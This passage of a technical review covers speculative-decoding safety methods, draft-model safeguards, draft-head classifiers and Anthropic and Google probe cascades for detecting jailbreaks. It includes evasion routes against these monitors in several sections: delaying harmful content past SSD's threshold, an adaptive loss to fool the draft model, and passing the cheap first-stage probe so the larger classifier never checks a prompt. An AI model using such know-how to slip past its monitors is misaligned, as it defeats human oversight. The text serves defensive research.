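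When a segment fails the safety check, SafeSpec returns to the text before it so that the harmful segment doesn't influence what comes next. A reflection prompt then tells the model to check whether the text is potentially harmful and, if so, to refuse. The draft model writes $K$ alternative segments, and SafeSpec picks the one that the target model's safety head scores highest.

If each alternative has a probability $p$ of passing the safety check, the probability that at least one passes is

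$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $K = 8$, the probability that all eight fail is $0.8^8 = 0.17$, so $P$ is 0.83. Xu and colleagues used $K = 20$, which would raise $P$ to 0.99. But if $p$ were 0.02, 20 samples would give a $P$ of 0.33. The reflection prompt is meant to raise $p$ so that fewer samples are needed.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using an average value of $p$ can overstate the method's success rate. If $p$ is 0.4 for half the prompts and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.2, but eight samples would succeed for only 49% of prompts, because more sampling doesn't help when $p$ is zero.

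In this calculation, a "safe" sample is one that the head passes, even if it is harmful. Suppose a jailbreak makes every sample harmful and the head wrongly passes 5% of them. The chance that at least one of 20 gets through is then $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Choosing the highest-scoring sample makes this worse, because it selects the harmful sample whose score is most wrong. There is also no minimum score, so if all 20 fail the check, the highest-scoring one can still enter the answer. A larger $K$ therefore helps only if safe continuations are common enough, and the head accurate enough, for the highest-scoring sample to be safe.

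### SafeSpec's results

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with an 8-billion-parameter one. The table gives the average success rate of seven jailbreak methods and the false-refusal rate on XSTest, both in per cent. It also gives speed on harmless maths and science problems, relative to running the target model alone. In the guard-model row, a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model reads each finished answer and replaces harmful ones with a refusal.

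| Method | Qwen: attack success | False refusals | Speed | DeepSeek: attack success | False refusals | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65 | 1 | 1.00× | 51 | 3 | 1.00× |
| Ordinary speculative decoding | 65 | 1 | 1.38× | 50 | 5 | 1.70× |
| SpecReason | 67 | 8 | 2.14× | 57 | 0 | 1.81× |
| SafeDecoding | 32 | 20 | 0.82× | 9 | 16 | 0.78× |
| SecDecoding | 22 | 42 | 0.61× | 53 | 3 | 0.57× |
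| Guard model | 2 | 22 | – | 3 | 25 | – |
| SafeSpec | 7 | 10 | 2.06× | 7 | 12 | 1.76× |

SafeSpec combined low attack success with high speed on both models. The paper's abstract reports a 15% improvement on Qwen, which is the percentage-point difference from SecDecoding. Compared with no defence, SafeSpec reduced attack success by 58 points.

Ordinary speculative decoding left the attack success rate almost unchanged, as the theory predicts. SpecReason's looser acceptance raised it from 51% to 57% on the DeepSeek model, mostly because one attack that targets the model's reasoning became much more effective. On Qwen, the difference was two percentage points.

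Most of SafeSpec's speed comes from accepting whole segments, since SpecReason, which does the same without any safety check, was slightly faster. Accepting whole segments also lowers accuracy. With SafeSpec, Qwen3-32B solved 96% of GSM8K problems, down from 98%, and 52% of the hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond, down from 58%. SpecReason scored 53% on GPQA-Diamond, so the safety features added little to the loss.

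SecDecoding did much worse here than in its developers' tests. It had no useful effect on the DeepSeek model and made Qwen refuse 42% of XSTest's harmless questions. Wang and colleagues had warned that the method depends on its small models' ability to recognise an attack, though differences between the two groups' setups may also have affected the results.

The guard model blocked more attacks than SafeSpec but refused about twice as many harmless questions. Xu and colleagues chose a very small guard model to match a tight memory budget. A larger one might have made fewer mistakes, so the comparison does not show that SafeSpec is better than guard models in general.

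Some of the safety head's training data resembled the tests. It included prompts that used DeepInception, one of the seven attacks in the evaluation, although they came from different harmful requests. Without that attack, the Qwen average rises only from 7% to 8%. The harmless training prompts came from XSTest, which was also used in the evaluation. Xu and colleagues removed those prompts from the test, but the head had still learned the benchmark's style, so false refusals could be more common on other kinds of harmless question.

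### Which parts of SafeSpec matter

To see what each part contributes, Xu and colleagues removed one at a time. Rates are in per cent.

| Version | Qwen: attack success | False refusals | DeepSeek: attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reflection prompt | 44 | 6 | 45 | 7 |
| One new sample instead of 20 | 27 | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| Refuse at the first unsafe segment | 1 | 73 | 2 | 64 |
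| Complete SafeSpec | 7 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The reflection prompt mattered most. Without it, attack success on Qwen was still 44% with 20 samples, which suggests that the draft model had almost no chance of producing a safe continuation for many jailbreaks.

Refusing as soon as the head raised an alarm stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked most of XSTest's harmless questions. Resampling makes a detector this inaccurate usable, because a false alarm then adds some delay but usually still leads to a helpful answer.

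The head's true false-alarm rate is unclear, though. Xu and colleagues also report that SafeSpec discarded an average of 0.32 unsafe segments per XSTest prompt, so at most 32% of prompts could have triggered an alarm. Yet refusing at the first alarm supposedly blocked 73%. The two experiments must have used different prompts or settings, or one of the figures is wrong.

Alarms averaged 0.04 per prompt on the maths and science problems and 3.81 under attack, where SafeSpec ran at 0.87 times the speed of the target alone. This slowdown matters little for ordinary traffic. If all requests took the target equally long, jailbreaks would have to make up about 78% of them before SafeSpec became slower overall than the target alone.

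SafeSpec should also cope better than SSD with an unsafe draft model, since the target's safety head checks every segment. It still lacks the exact rule's guarantee, because a harmful segment that the head rates as safe and that scores well for quality enters the answer even if the target would have refused. A draft model that produced mostly harmful text would also lower $p$, leaving fewer safe alternatives to choose from. Xu and colleagues did not test a tampered draft model, but replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter draft model with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter one gave similar results, with 5% attack success and 11% false refusals.

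### Attackers who know the defence

The SSD and SafeSpec papers both tested standard attacks that were not adapted to either method, so the reported attack success rates probably underestimate how often a determined attacker could succeed.

An attacker who knew SSD's settings could ask for a long harmless introduction before the harmful part. Once the threshold had fallen to zero, SSD would rarely switch to its safety scheme. The attacker could also use a jailbreak that works on both models. The small model would then draft harmful text, the blend would accept it, and the match ratio would stay high.

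SafeSpec checks the answer from beginning to end, so delay alone would not help an attacker. The attacker would need a prompt that leads the models to write harmful segments that the safety head rates as safe. Alotaibi and Ahmed's adapted prompts all got past the layer-16 probe on Vicuna, but that probe read only the prompt, which the attacker controls directly. Controlling the hidden state at the end of every generated segment should be harder. But each alarm makes SafeSpec generate 20 more candidates and keep the one its head rates highest, so SafeSpec itself would do part of the search for the head's mistakes.

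## Draft models and draft heads as separate monitors

SSD and SafeSpec let safety checks change what the target model writes. A draft model or draft head can also work purely as a monitor, leaving the target's decoding unchanged. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026), a small model drafts answers to a prompt, and a guard model reads them before the target starts. This design missed fewer jailbreaks than a guard that saw only the prompt, but most of the improvement came from one type of attack. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns a draft head into a classifier for text that the target has already processed. The classifier roughly matched much larger guard models on a small test of prompt safety. Neither group tested attacks adapted to its monitor.

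### Letting a small model answer first

A guard model that reads only the prompt has to predict whether the answer will be harmful. Llama Guard 2, used this way, caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN jailbreaks that Cai and colleagues built against Llama-3-70B. A guard that also reads the answer has more information. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven models to about 6,000 prompts, and 3.7% of the answers were harmful. When the guard model WildGuard read only the prompts, 6% of the cases it flagged had a harmful answer. When it also read the answers, that share rose to 50%, but the proportion of harmful answers it caught fell from 84% to 74%.

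Waiting for the target's answer is slow and wastes computation if the guard then blocks it. Cai and colleagues use cheap drafts instead:

1. A small draft model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2 reads the prompt with each draft and labels the pair safe or unsafe. If the draft model refuses, that also counts as a sign of a harmful prompt.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts count as unsafe, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses. Otherwise, the target answers the prompt as usual.

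The user never sees the drafts, so their quality matters little. In one example, a jailbreak asked for a bot that automates hate speech. OPT-125M, which has less than 1/500 of the target model's parameters, replied with a rambling remark about how often the bot would try to kill its author. The reply was useless to an attacker but unsafe enough to reveal the jailbreak. Weak refusal training is therefore an advantage here, although it is a danger when the draft model's tokens can reach the user.

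### Which jailbreaks carry over

The method needs prompts that jailbreak a large model to produce harmful drafts from a small one as well. To test this, Cai and colleagues used three attack systems, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, against Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts from 50 harmful requests, then collected 4.23 million answers from six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They define the transfer rate as

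$$\text{TR} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big(\ell^{L}_{i} \wedge \ell^{S}_{ij}\big),$$

where $I$ is the set of requests and $b$ is the number of drafts. The term in brackets is 1 if the large model's answer and the small model's draft $j$ are both unsafe, and 0 otherwise. If the large model complies and four of 20 drafts are unsafe, the request contributes 0.2.

GCG's prompts transferred well to OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, at rates of up to 0.88, and much less well to two newer SmolLM2 models. AutoDAN's highest rate was 0.53, but most of its rates were below 0.2, and prompts built against Phi-3-medium had a rate of almost zero. This formula also counts an attack that fails on the large model as a failure to transfer, so some of the low rates may reflect weak attacks. Rates were often above 0.6 for requests about hacking, violence, theft and misinformation, and generally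 lower for those about fraud, drugs and cyberbullying.

The detector can work even when transfer is far from complete, because harmless prompts almost never led to unsafe drafts. Suppose each draft for a jailbreak has a 30% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of 20 drafts are unsafe is then 89%. If each draft has only a 10% chance of being unsafe, that falls to 13%. Refusing after a single unsafe draft would catch 88% of these harder jailbreaks, but if the guard wrongly flagged 1% of drafts for harmless prompts, the system would also refuse 18% of those prompts.

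In practice the drafts are not independent, because Cai and colleagues generate them with beam search, which tends to produce variations on the same text. This may be why the number of drafts made little difference to the share of missed attacks, except under the single-draft rule.

### Why a small model falls for the same prompt

Similar models tend to have similar weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the similarity of two models by checking whether each model's hidden states placed the same harmless prompts close together. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer.

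Angell and colleagues also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better from the imitator to the original. Training the draft model on the target's answers in the same way might improve the safeguard. But the safeguard needs jailbreaks to transfer from the target to the draft model, and they did not measure transfer from the original to the imitator in this experiment.

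Very small models may also produce harmful drafts simply because they answer harmful requests anyway. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 small chat models on 70 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that received harmful answers from five models with the same names and sizes as Cai and colleagues' draft models.

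| Model | No jailbreak | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 48.6 | 40.0 | 1.4 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 47.1 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 52.9 | 58.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.9 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.4 | 42.9 | 30.0 |

SmolLM-135M gave more harmful answers without a jailbreak than with GCG. The model could apparently still answer the request despite the string that GCG adds. AutoDAN buries the request in a long, elaborate prompt, which the two smallest models could hardly follow. Among the small models, AutoDAN tended to work better on larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' better instruction following.

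A good draft model for this purpose is therefore bad at refusing but capable enough to understand the jailbreak. Cai and colleagues used OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M in the final system. Both need little compute and transferred well with GCG, but models this small are a poor choice against AutoDAN.

### Missed attacks, delay and false alarms

With OPT-125M as the draft model, the system reduced the share of missed attacks by 57% for GCG and 7.7% for AutoDAN, compared with Llama Guard 2 given only the prompt. The average of these two reductions is 32.4%, which excludes PAIR, the third attack in the study. With SmolLM-135M, the average reduction was 29.0%.

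Cai and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or shares of the original misses. For AutoDAN on Llama-3-70B, where the prompt-only guard missed 28.4% of attacks, an average reduction would leave 21% to 26% of them undetected.

The design also missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average than the same guard reading the target's finished answer, but the standard deviation was 44.7%. It did consistently better on Llama-3, but given that spread, it must have done worse in at least some of the other comparisons.

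The system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to block an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the prompt-only guard. Waiting for the target model's answer took up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3-medium and over 334 seconds with Qwen1.5-72B. But answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the Qwen model generated at most about three tokens per second. A well-run server is much faster, so the system would save less time there.

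A guard can also read an answer while the target is still writing it. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, classifiers that saw only the first 30% of an answer achieved about 85% to 95% of their full-answer performance. A guard that stops harmful answers at that point would be a fairer comparison than one that waits for the end.

The reported increase in response time for harmless prompts was 0.59%. A one-second delay would be that small only if the whole answer took nearly three minutes, and it would add 10% to a ten-second answer.

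The guard can also use a lot of computation while adding only a short delay, because it processes many drafts in parallel. If the prompt and each of 20 drafts are 100 tokens long, the 8-billion-parameter guard processes 4,000 tokens, which takes about as much arithmetic as running a 70-billion-parameter target on 460 tokens. Reusing the guard's KV cache for the prompt would roughly halve this. Since extra drafts hardly helped, generating fewer would save more.

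The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the prompt-only guard. These were ordinary requests for writing, reasoning and general knowledge, not the dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest. The 98% is also hard to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' finding that accuracy on harmless prompts rises with the threshold and reaches 95% at 20%. The main test used a stricter threshold of 15%, so accuracy should have been below 95%.

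### When the draft model doesn't understand

If a jailbreak confuses the draft model, the drafts will probably be irrelevant and harmless, so they add little. The guard may still catch the attack because it also reads the prompt. The small improvement on AutoDAN fits this explanation.

Other attacks could exploit the same gap. Wang and colleagues found that small models were almost immune to jailbreaks in less common languages because they understood those languages poorly. Some also resisted Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over several messages, because they lost track of its aim. A large target model might understand both kinds of attack. Encoding the request could defeat the guard as well as the draft model. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that encrypted instructions reduced their performance more than any other type of attack.

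Even without such tricks, one model's answer only imperfectly predicts another's. Of Mishra and colleagues' 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. The safeguard can partly compensate by flagging the prompt itself, but it has no direct information about what the target will write.

Cai and colleagues describe an adaptive attack but did not run it. The attacker would search for a prompt that makes a harmful answer likely from the target and unlikely from the draft model:

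$$L = -\log p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p_{\text{draft}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the harmful answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to evading the draft model. They argue that the search would be difficult because the two models tokenize text differently. This hinders attacks such as GCG, which use gradients to choose individual tokens, but it would not stop an attacker who rewrites whole sentences, as PAIR does, and keeps only the versions that pass the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search evaded probes in much the same way. Both draft models here are free to download, so an attacker who knew which one a service used could test attacks offline.

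### Turning a draft head into a classifier

*Speculative Probing* uses the draft head's ability to read the whole text so far and needs no drafts. The head already does this reading when a service uses it to speed up decoding.

The draft head in Qwen3.5 models is a single transformer layer. To draft a token, it combines the target's last hidden state and the embedding of the token that comes next into one vector, then processes that vector. Zhang and colleagues replace the token's embedding with a soft prompt, a learned vector that does not correspond to any word. They train it so that the head's output helps answer a question such as whether the user's request is unsafe. A learned weight vector then turns the output into a probability, as in an ordinary probe. Training changes only the soft prompt and the weight vector, leaving the target and the draft head frozen.

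A single pass through one layer allows only limited computation, so Zhang and colleagues also tested two and five soft prompts in sequence. The head combines its output from each pass with the next soft prompt and processes the result. It also works recursively in ordinary decoding, when it drafts several tokens ahead.

The soft prompt can draw on the whole text because the head's own KV cache covers every earlier token. For the soft prompt's query $q$, attention gives

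$$o = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q K'^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V',$$

where $K'$ and $V'$ contain the cached keys and values plus the new ones, and $d_h$ is the length of each key. The classifier can therefore look back at a suspicious phrase in the middle of a long document. A probe on the last token can use that phrase only if the target has carried the relevant information forward.

The classifier runs only on text that the target has already checked, and the software then discards the soft prompt's keys and values, so drafting and acceptance continue as before. Unlike Cai and colleagues' safeguard, the classifier cannot block a request until the target has processed the prompt. It can still block the request before the target starts answering, and it can check the answer while the target generates it.

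### Parameters and computation

With $k$ soft prompts and hidden states of length $d$, the method trains $(k+1)d$ numbers. For Qwen3.5-9B, where $d$ is 4,096, one soft prompt and the weight vector total 8,192 numbers. Zhang and colleagues give a range of about 16,000 to 20,000 per task for the method in general, compared with 8 billion parameters for a typical guard model. A service could train a separate set for each detection task and run them all on the same cache.

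For a text of $n$ tokens, the added computation grows as

$$O(knd + kd^2).$$

The first term covers attention to the earlier tokens, and the second covers the rest of the layer. The main alternative in the experiments is MultiMax, a probe that Google developed for its Gemini models. It runs a small network on the hidden state of every token and keeps the highest scores, so one suspicious token can trigger it. Its compute grows as $O(ndd')$, where $d'$ is the small network's width, which is 100 in these experiments.

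With 2,000 tokens and $d = 4{,}096$, these formulas give about 25 million operations for one soft prompt and 819 million for MultiMax. The soft prompt loses this advantage on shorter texts. According to the formulas, this happens at about 41 tokens, but they leave out constant factors and the many large matrices in a transformer layer, so the real crossover is probably at several hundred. Most prompts in the safety test had fewer than 50 tokens.

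MultiMax and a draft head both need little compute compared with the target, which needs about 18 trillion operations to read 2,000 tokens if it has 9 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter guard model needs nearly as many, so either method saves a great deal of compute compared with a guard. Because both need so little, the choice between them should depend mostly on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compare compute by formula and do not report running times.

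### Results on four tasks

In a preliminary test, the classifier had to find personal information hidden in documents of about 2,000 tokens. The classifier with one soft prompt and MultiMax both got all 100 test documents right, while a probe that read a single summary vector got 72% right. The researchers made the positive examples by inserting text from another dataset, so the classifiers may have been detecting the change of subject or style instead.

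The main experiments covered four tasks. The first was to detect whether a user's message contradicts the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In one example, the system prompt required at least 27 highlighted passages and the user asked for exactly 26. The second and third were to detect whether the model's written reasoning goes in circles and whether it explores several approaches. The last was to detect unsafe prompts in several languages.

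The table gives accuracy in per cent with Qwen3.5-27B as the target. The last-token probe is a small network with several million parameters.

| Task | Test examples | Last-token probe | MultiMax | One soft prompt | Two | Five | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | 300 | 81.7 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Repetitive reasoning | 200 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 51.5 |
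| Several approaches | 200 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 53.0 |
| Prompt safety | 500 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

The draft head clearly beat the last-token probe on contradictory instructions and on reasoning with several approaches. The other differences are small for tests of this size. On 200 examples, even the gap between 85.0% and 81.5% is only seven answers. Extra soft prompts did not consistently improve results. The last-token probe may also have been at a disadvantage because it read the final layer, while MultiMax read a middle layer, where earlier probes often worked best.

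GPT-5.4-mini's near-chance scores on the reasoning tasks do not show that it can't do them. It was scored against labels from another model, GPT-5.4, and the two models had different instructions for the repetition task. GPT-5.4 was told to flag only obvious, meaningless loops, while GPT-5.4-mini was asked about any noticeable repetition.

The next table gives the prompt-safety results for every target.

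| Target model | Last-token probe | MultiMax | One soft prompt | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3 | 80.5 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.1 | 80.5 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 65.2 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

On the same test, the 8-billion-parameter guard models Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 scored 74.5% and 67.3%. With the Qwen targets, the draft head clearly outscored Llama Guard and matched or slightly exceeded Qwen3Guard. However, Zhang and colleagues had trained it on 10,000 prompts from the same dataset, an advantage the guards didn't have. With MiniCPM, the draft head scored below both guards.

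The labels may limit how high any classifier can score. One prompt that the dataset labels "unsafe", translated from Arabic, asks whether the model thinks Joe Biden is an idiot. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that many apparent errors by guard models on public safety benchmarks are disagreements about labels.

The results were more encouraging on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. Without further training, the Qwen3.5-9B draft head with two soft prompts scored 79.0%, while MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0% and the last-token probe from 74.1% to 69.0%. Probes often fail on unfamiliar prompts, so this advantage could matter more than small differences on the original test. However, the result comes from one comparison on one target model.

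### From balanced tests to real traffic

Half the prompts in the safety test were unsafe, but harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor correctly classifies 78% of harmful requests and 78% of harmless ones. It would flag 22% of harmless requests, and only about one flag in 280 would be correct.

A developer would set a stricter threshold, but can't tell from accuracy how many harmful requests the monitor would still catch. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a safety classifier with an average accuracy of 80.6%. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When it was allowed to flag no more than 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. The same base model, trained to classify without reasoning first, caught 40.0% at that limit.

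Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy, and their test is too small to reliably measure performance at a low false-alarm rate. With about 250 harmless prompts, a 1% limit allows two false alarms, so one or two unusual prompts could decide the threshold. Even a monitor with no false alarms on 250 prompts could have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends testing detectors at fixed, low false-alarm rates, since even modest rates can make a safeguard unusable when most traffic is harmless.

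The method also needs a good draft head and thousands of labelled examples per task. Qwen3.5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Preview come with draft heads that their developers trained together with the main model. MiniCPM4.1's head, of a type called Eagle3, was added later and trained on far less data. This may explain its weaker results, particularly on reasoning with several approaches, where it scored at most 66.5%, compared with 68.0% for the last-token probe. But every method did worse on MiniCPM than on the Qwen models, so the model itself may be part of the cause.

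Zhang and colleagues tested only single-layer heads, and newer heads might give a classifier more useful information. *Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a four-layer head that attends directly to the target model's KV cache.

They did not test adaptive attacks either. Keeping the soft prompt secret would offer limited protection for an openly available model, because an attacker could download the model and its draft head, train a similar classifier on public data, and search for jailbreaks that this classifier rates as safe. It is unknown how often those jailbreaks would also get past the service's own classifier.

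## Cheap probes in front of larger classifiers at Anthropic and Google

Harmful requests are so rare that a monitor with ordinary accuracy raises far more false alarms than true ones. Anthropic and Google address this with a cascade of classifiers. A probe that needs little compute checks every request and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, while a single model still writes all the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version at Anthropic that used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier classifier that checked everything, and that flagged 0.05% of real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar probes developed for Google's main family of language models.

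An attack that the probe rates as harmless never reaches the larger classifier. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured this effect on attacks against websites. When one type of attack was missing from the first stage's training data, one of their cascades flagged only 19% of those attacks, while the second stage alone flagged 99%.

### What a second stage saves and what it cannot recover

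As in any cascade, the average cost per request depends on the costs of the two stages, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and on the share $f$ that the first stage escalates:

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

This is less than the cost of running the second stage on everything if $f$ is below $1 - C_1/C_2$.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their first cascade from two fine-tuned language models. The first used about a third as much compute per request as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. Even with no escalation, total compute would have fallen by less than a quarter, so to save much more they needed a first stage that used less compute.

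The limit on detection follows just as directly. Let $r_1$ be the share of harmful requests that the first stage escalates, and $r_{2\mid 1}$ the share of those that the second stage then flags. The cascade catches

$$r = r_1\, r_{2\mid 1} \le r_1.$$

If the first stage escalates 90% of harmful requests, the cascade can't catch more than 90%, however good the second stage is.

The same multiplication reduces false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the first stage escalates 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the escalated requests are harmful. If the second stage flags 95% of those harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones it sees, 63% of its flags are correct. The cascade catches 85.5% of all harmful requests, and the second stage runs on only about 5% of traffic. The second stage may do worse in practice, because the harmless requests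 that reach it are the ones that look most harmful.

A developer can raise $r_1$ by lowering the first stage's threshold, but this also raises $f$ and therefore the cost.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two separate language models to guard a main model. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the main model's answer as it was being written and could stop it partway. Another language model generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which gives the method its name.

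Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They offered up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One had seemed to, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered.

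The red-teamers attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues later built a practical version, trained to block information about chemical weapons. It refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In an automated test with new types of jailbreak, it blocked over 95% of attempts, while the model's own refusal training blocked 14%. This version did not go through the same 3,000 hours of human red-teaming as the prototype.

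### Reusing the guarded model's computation

Most of the 23.7% overhead came from running extra language models. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a way to reuse the guarded model's own computation. They trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of different sizes.

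One detector was a copy of the main model with only its last layer retrained, so it could share all the earlier layers. It added roughly 4% to the main model's compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model. A probe that added about 0.1% had performance between that of separate classifiers that use 2% and 9%. These compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

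How the probe combined its readings from different tokens made a large difference. A probe that averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long text. The better probe scored every token and kept a running average that favours recent tokens:

$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the score for token $t$. The final score was the highest value that $m_t$ reached. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains ten harmful tokens that score 0.9, while the others score 0.05. The plain average is 0.06, but the running average rises from 0.05 to 0.85 within four harmful tokens.

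Using either this probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cuts the compute needed for a very large classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. By the compute formula, the probe must escalate no more than 9.9% of traffic to achieve a tenfold saving.

The cascade sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though screening inputs with a probe can't increase the large classifier's detections at a fixed threshold. The probe removes some of the large classifier's false alarms, so the developer can loosen that classifier's threshold and catch more attacks at the same overall false-alarm rate.

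Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the probes. They warned that if an attacker could get the weak first stage to classify a prompt as safe with high confidence, the stronger model would never check that prompt.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

In further tests, Anthropic found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful when a classifier evaluated it alone. Such attacks can be less useful to the attacker because the disguise also makes the task harder for the model. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those results suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

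Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the main model generates it, with the prompt still in its context. This used 50% more compute than the two guards, because a larger model now read the answers.

The two-stage cascade of language models reduced that cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer and more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3, so the cascade itself accounted for a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, and the difference may be because the one-third cost ratio is approximate.

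### Training a probe to watch every token

The final design replaces the first-stage language model with a probe. For each token $t$, the probe joins the hidden states from all the model's layers into one vector $\psi_t$ and computes a weighted sum, $z_t = v^\top\psi_t + b$. Like other probes, it adds almost no computation, about 377,000 operations per token in a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 entries.

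Training such a probe is awkward because each training label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the exchange at every token. A harmful conversation often starts innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly rating that start as harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm, and they weighted each position's loss by how harmful the probe thought the exchange was at that point:

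$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score, $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, and $\tau$ is a setting they fixed at 1.

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an answer are −3, 0 and 3. The weights are then 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.09, because the correct high score at the end gets nearly all the weight and the incorrect low score at the start gets almost none. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.93, because the heavily weighted high score is a false alarm. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.26 in both cases. The larger loss for a false alarm suits a monitor that works during generation, where a single alarm stops the answer.

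They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small language model that had served as the first stage and almost as well as the larger one. Probes that read fewer layers or were trained without the averaging or the weighting did worse. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

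Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than either alone. Their scores on jailbreaks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers did, so each could catch some of the other's mistakes. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

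$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

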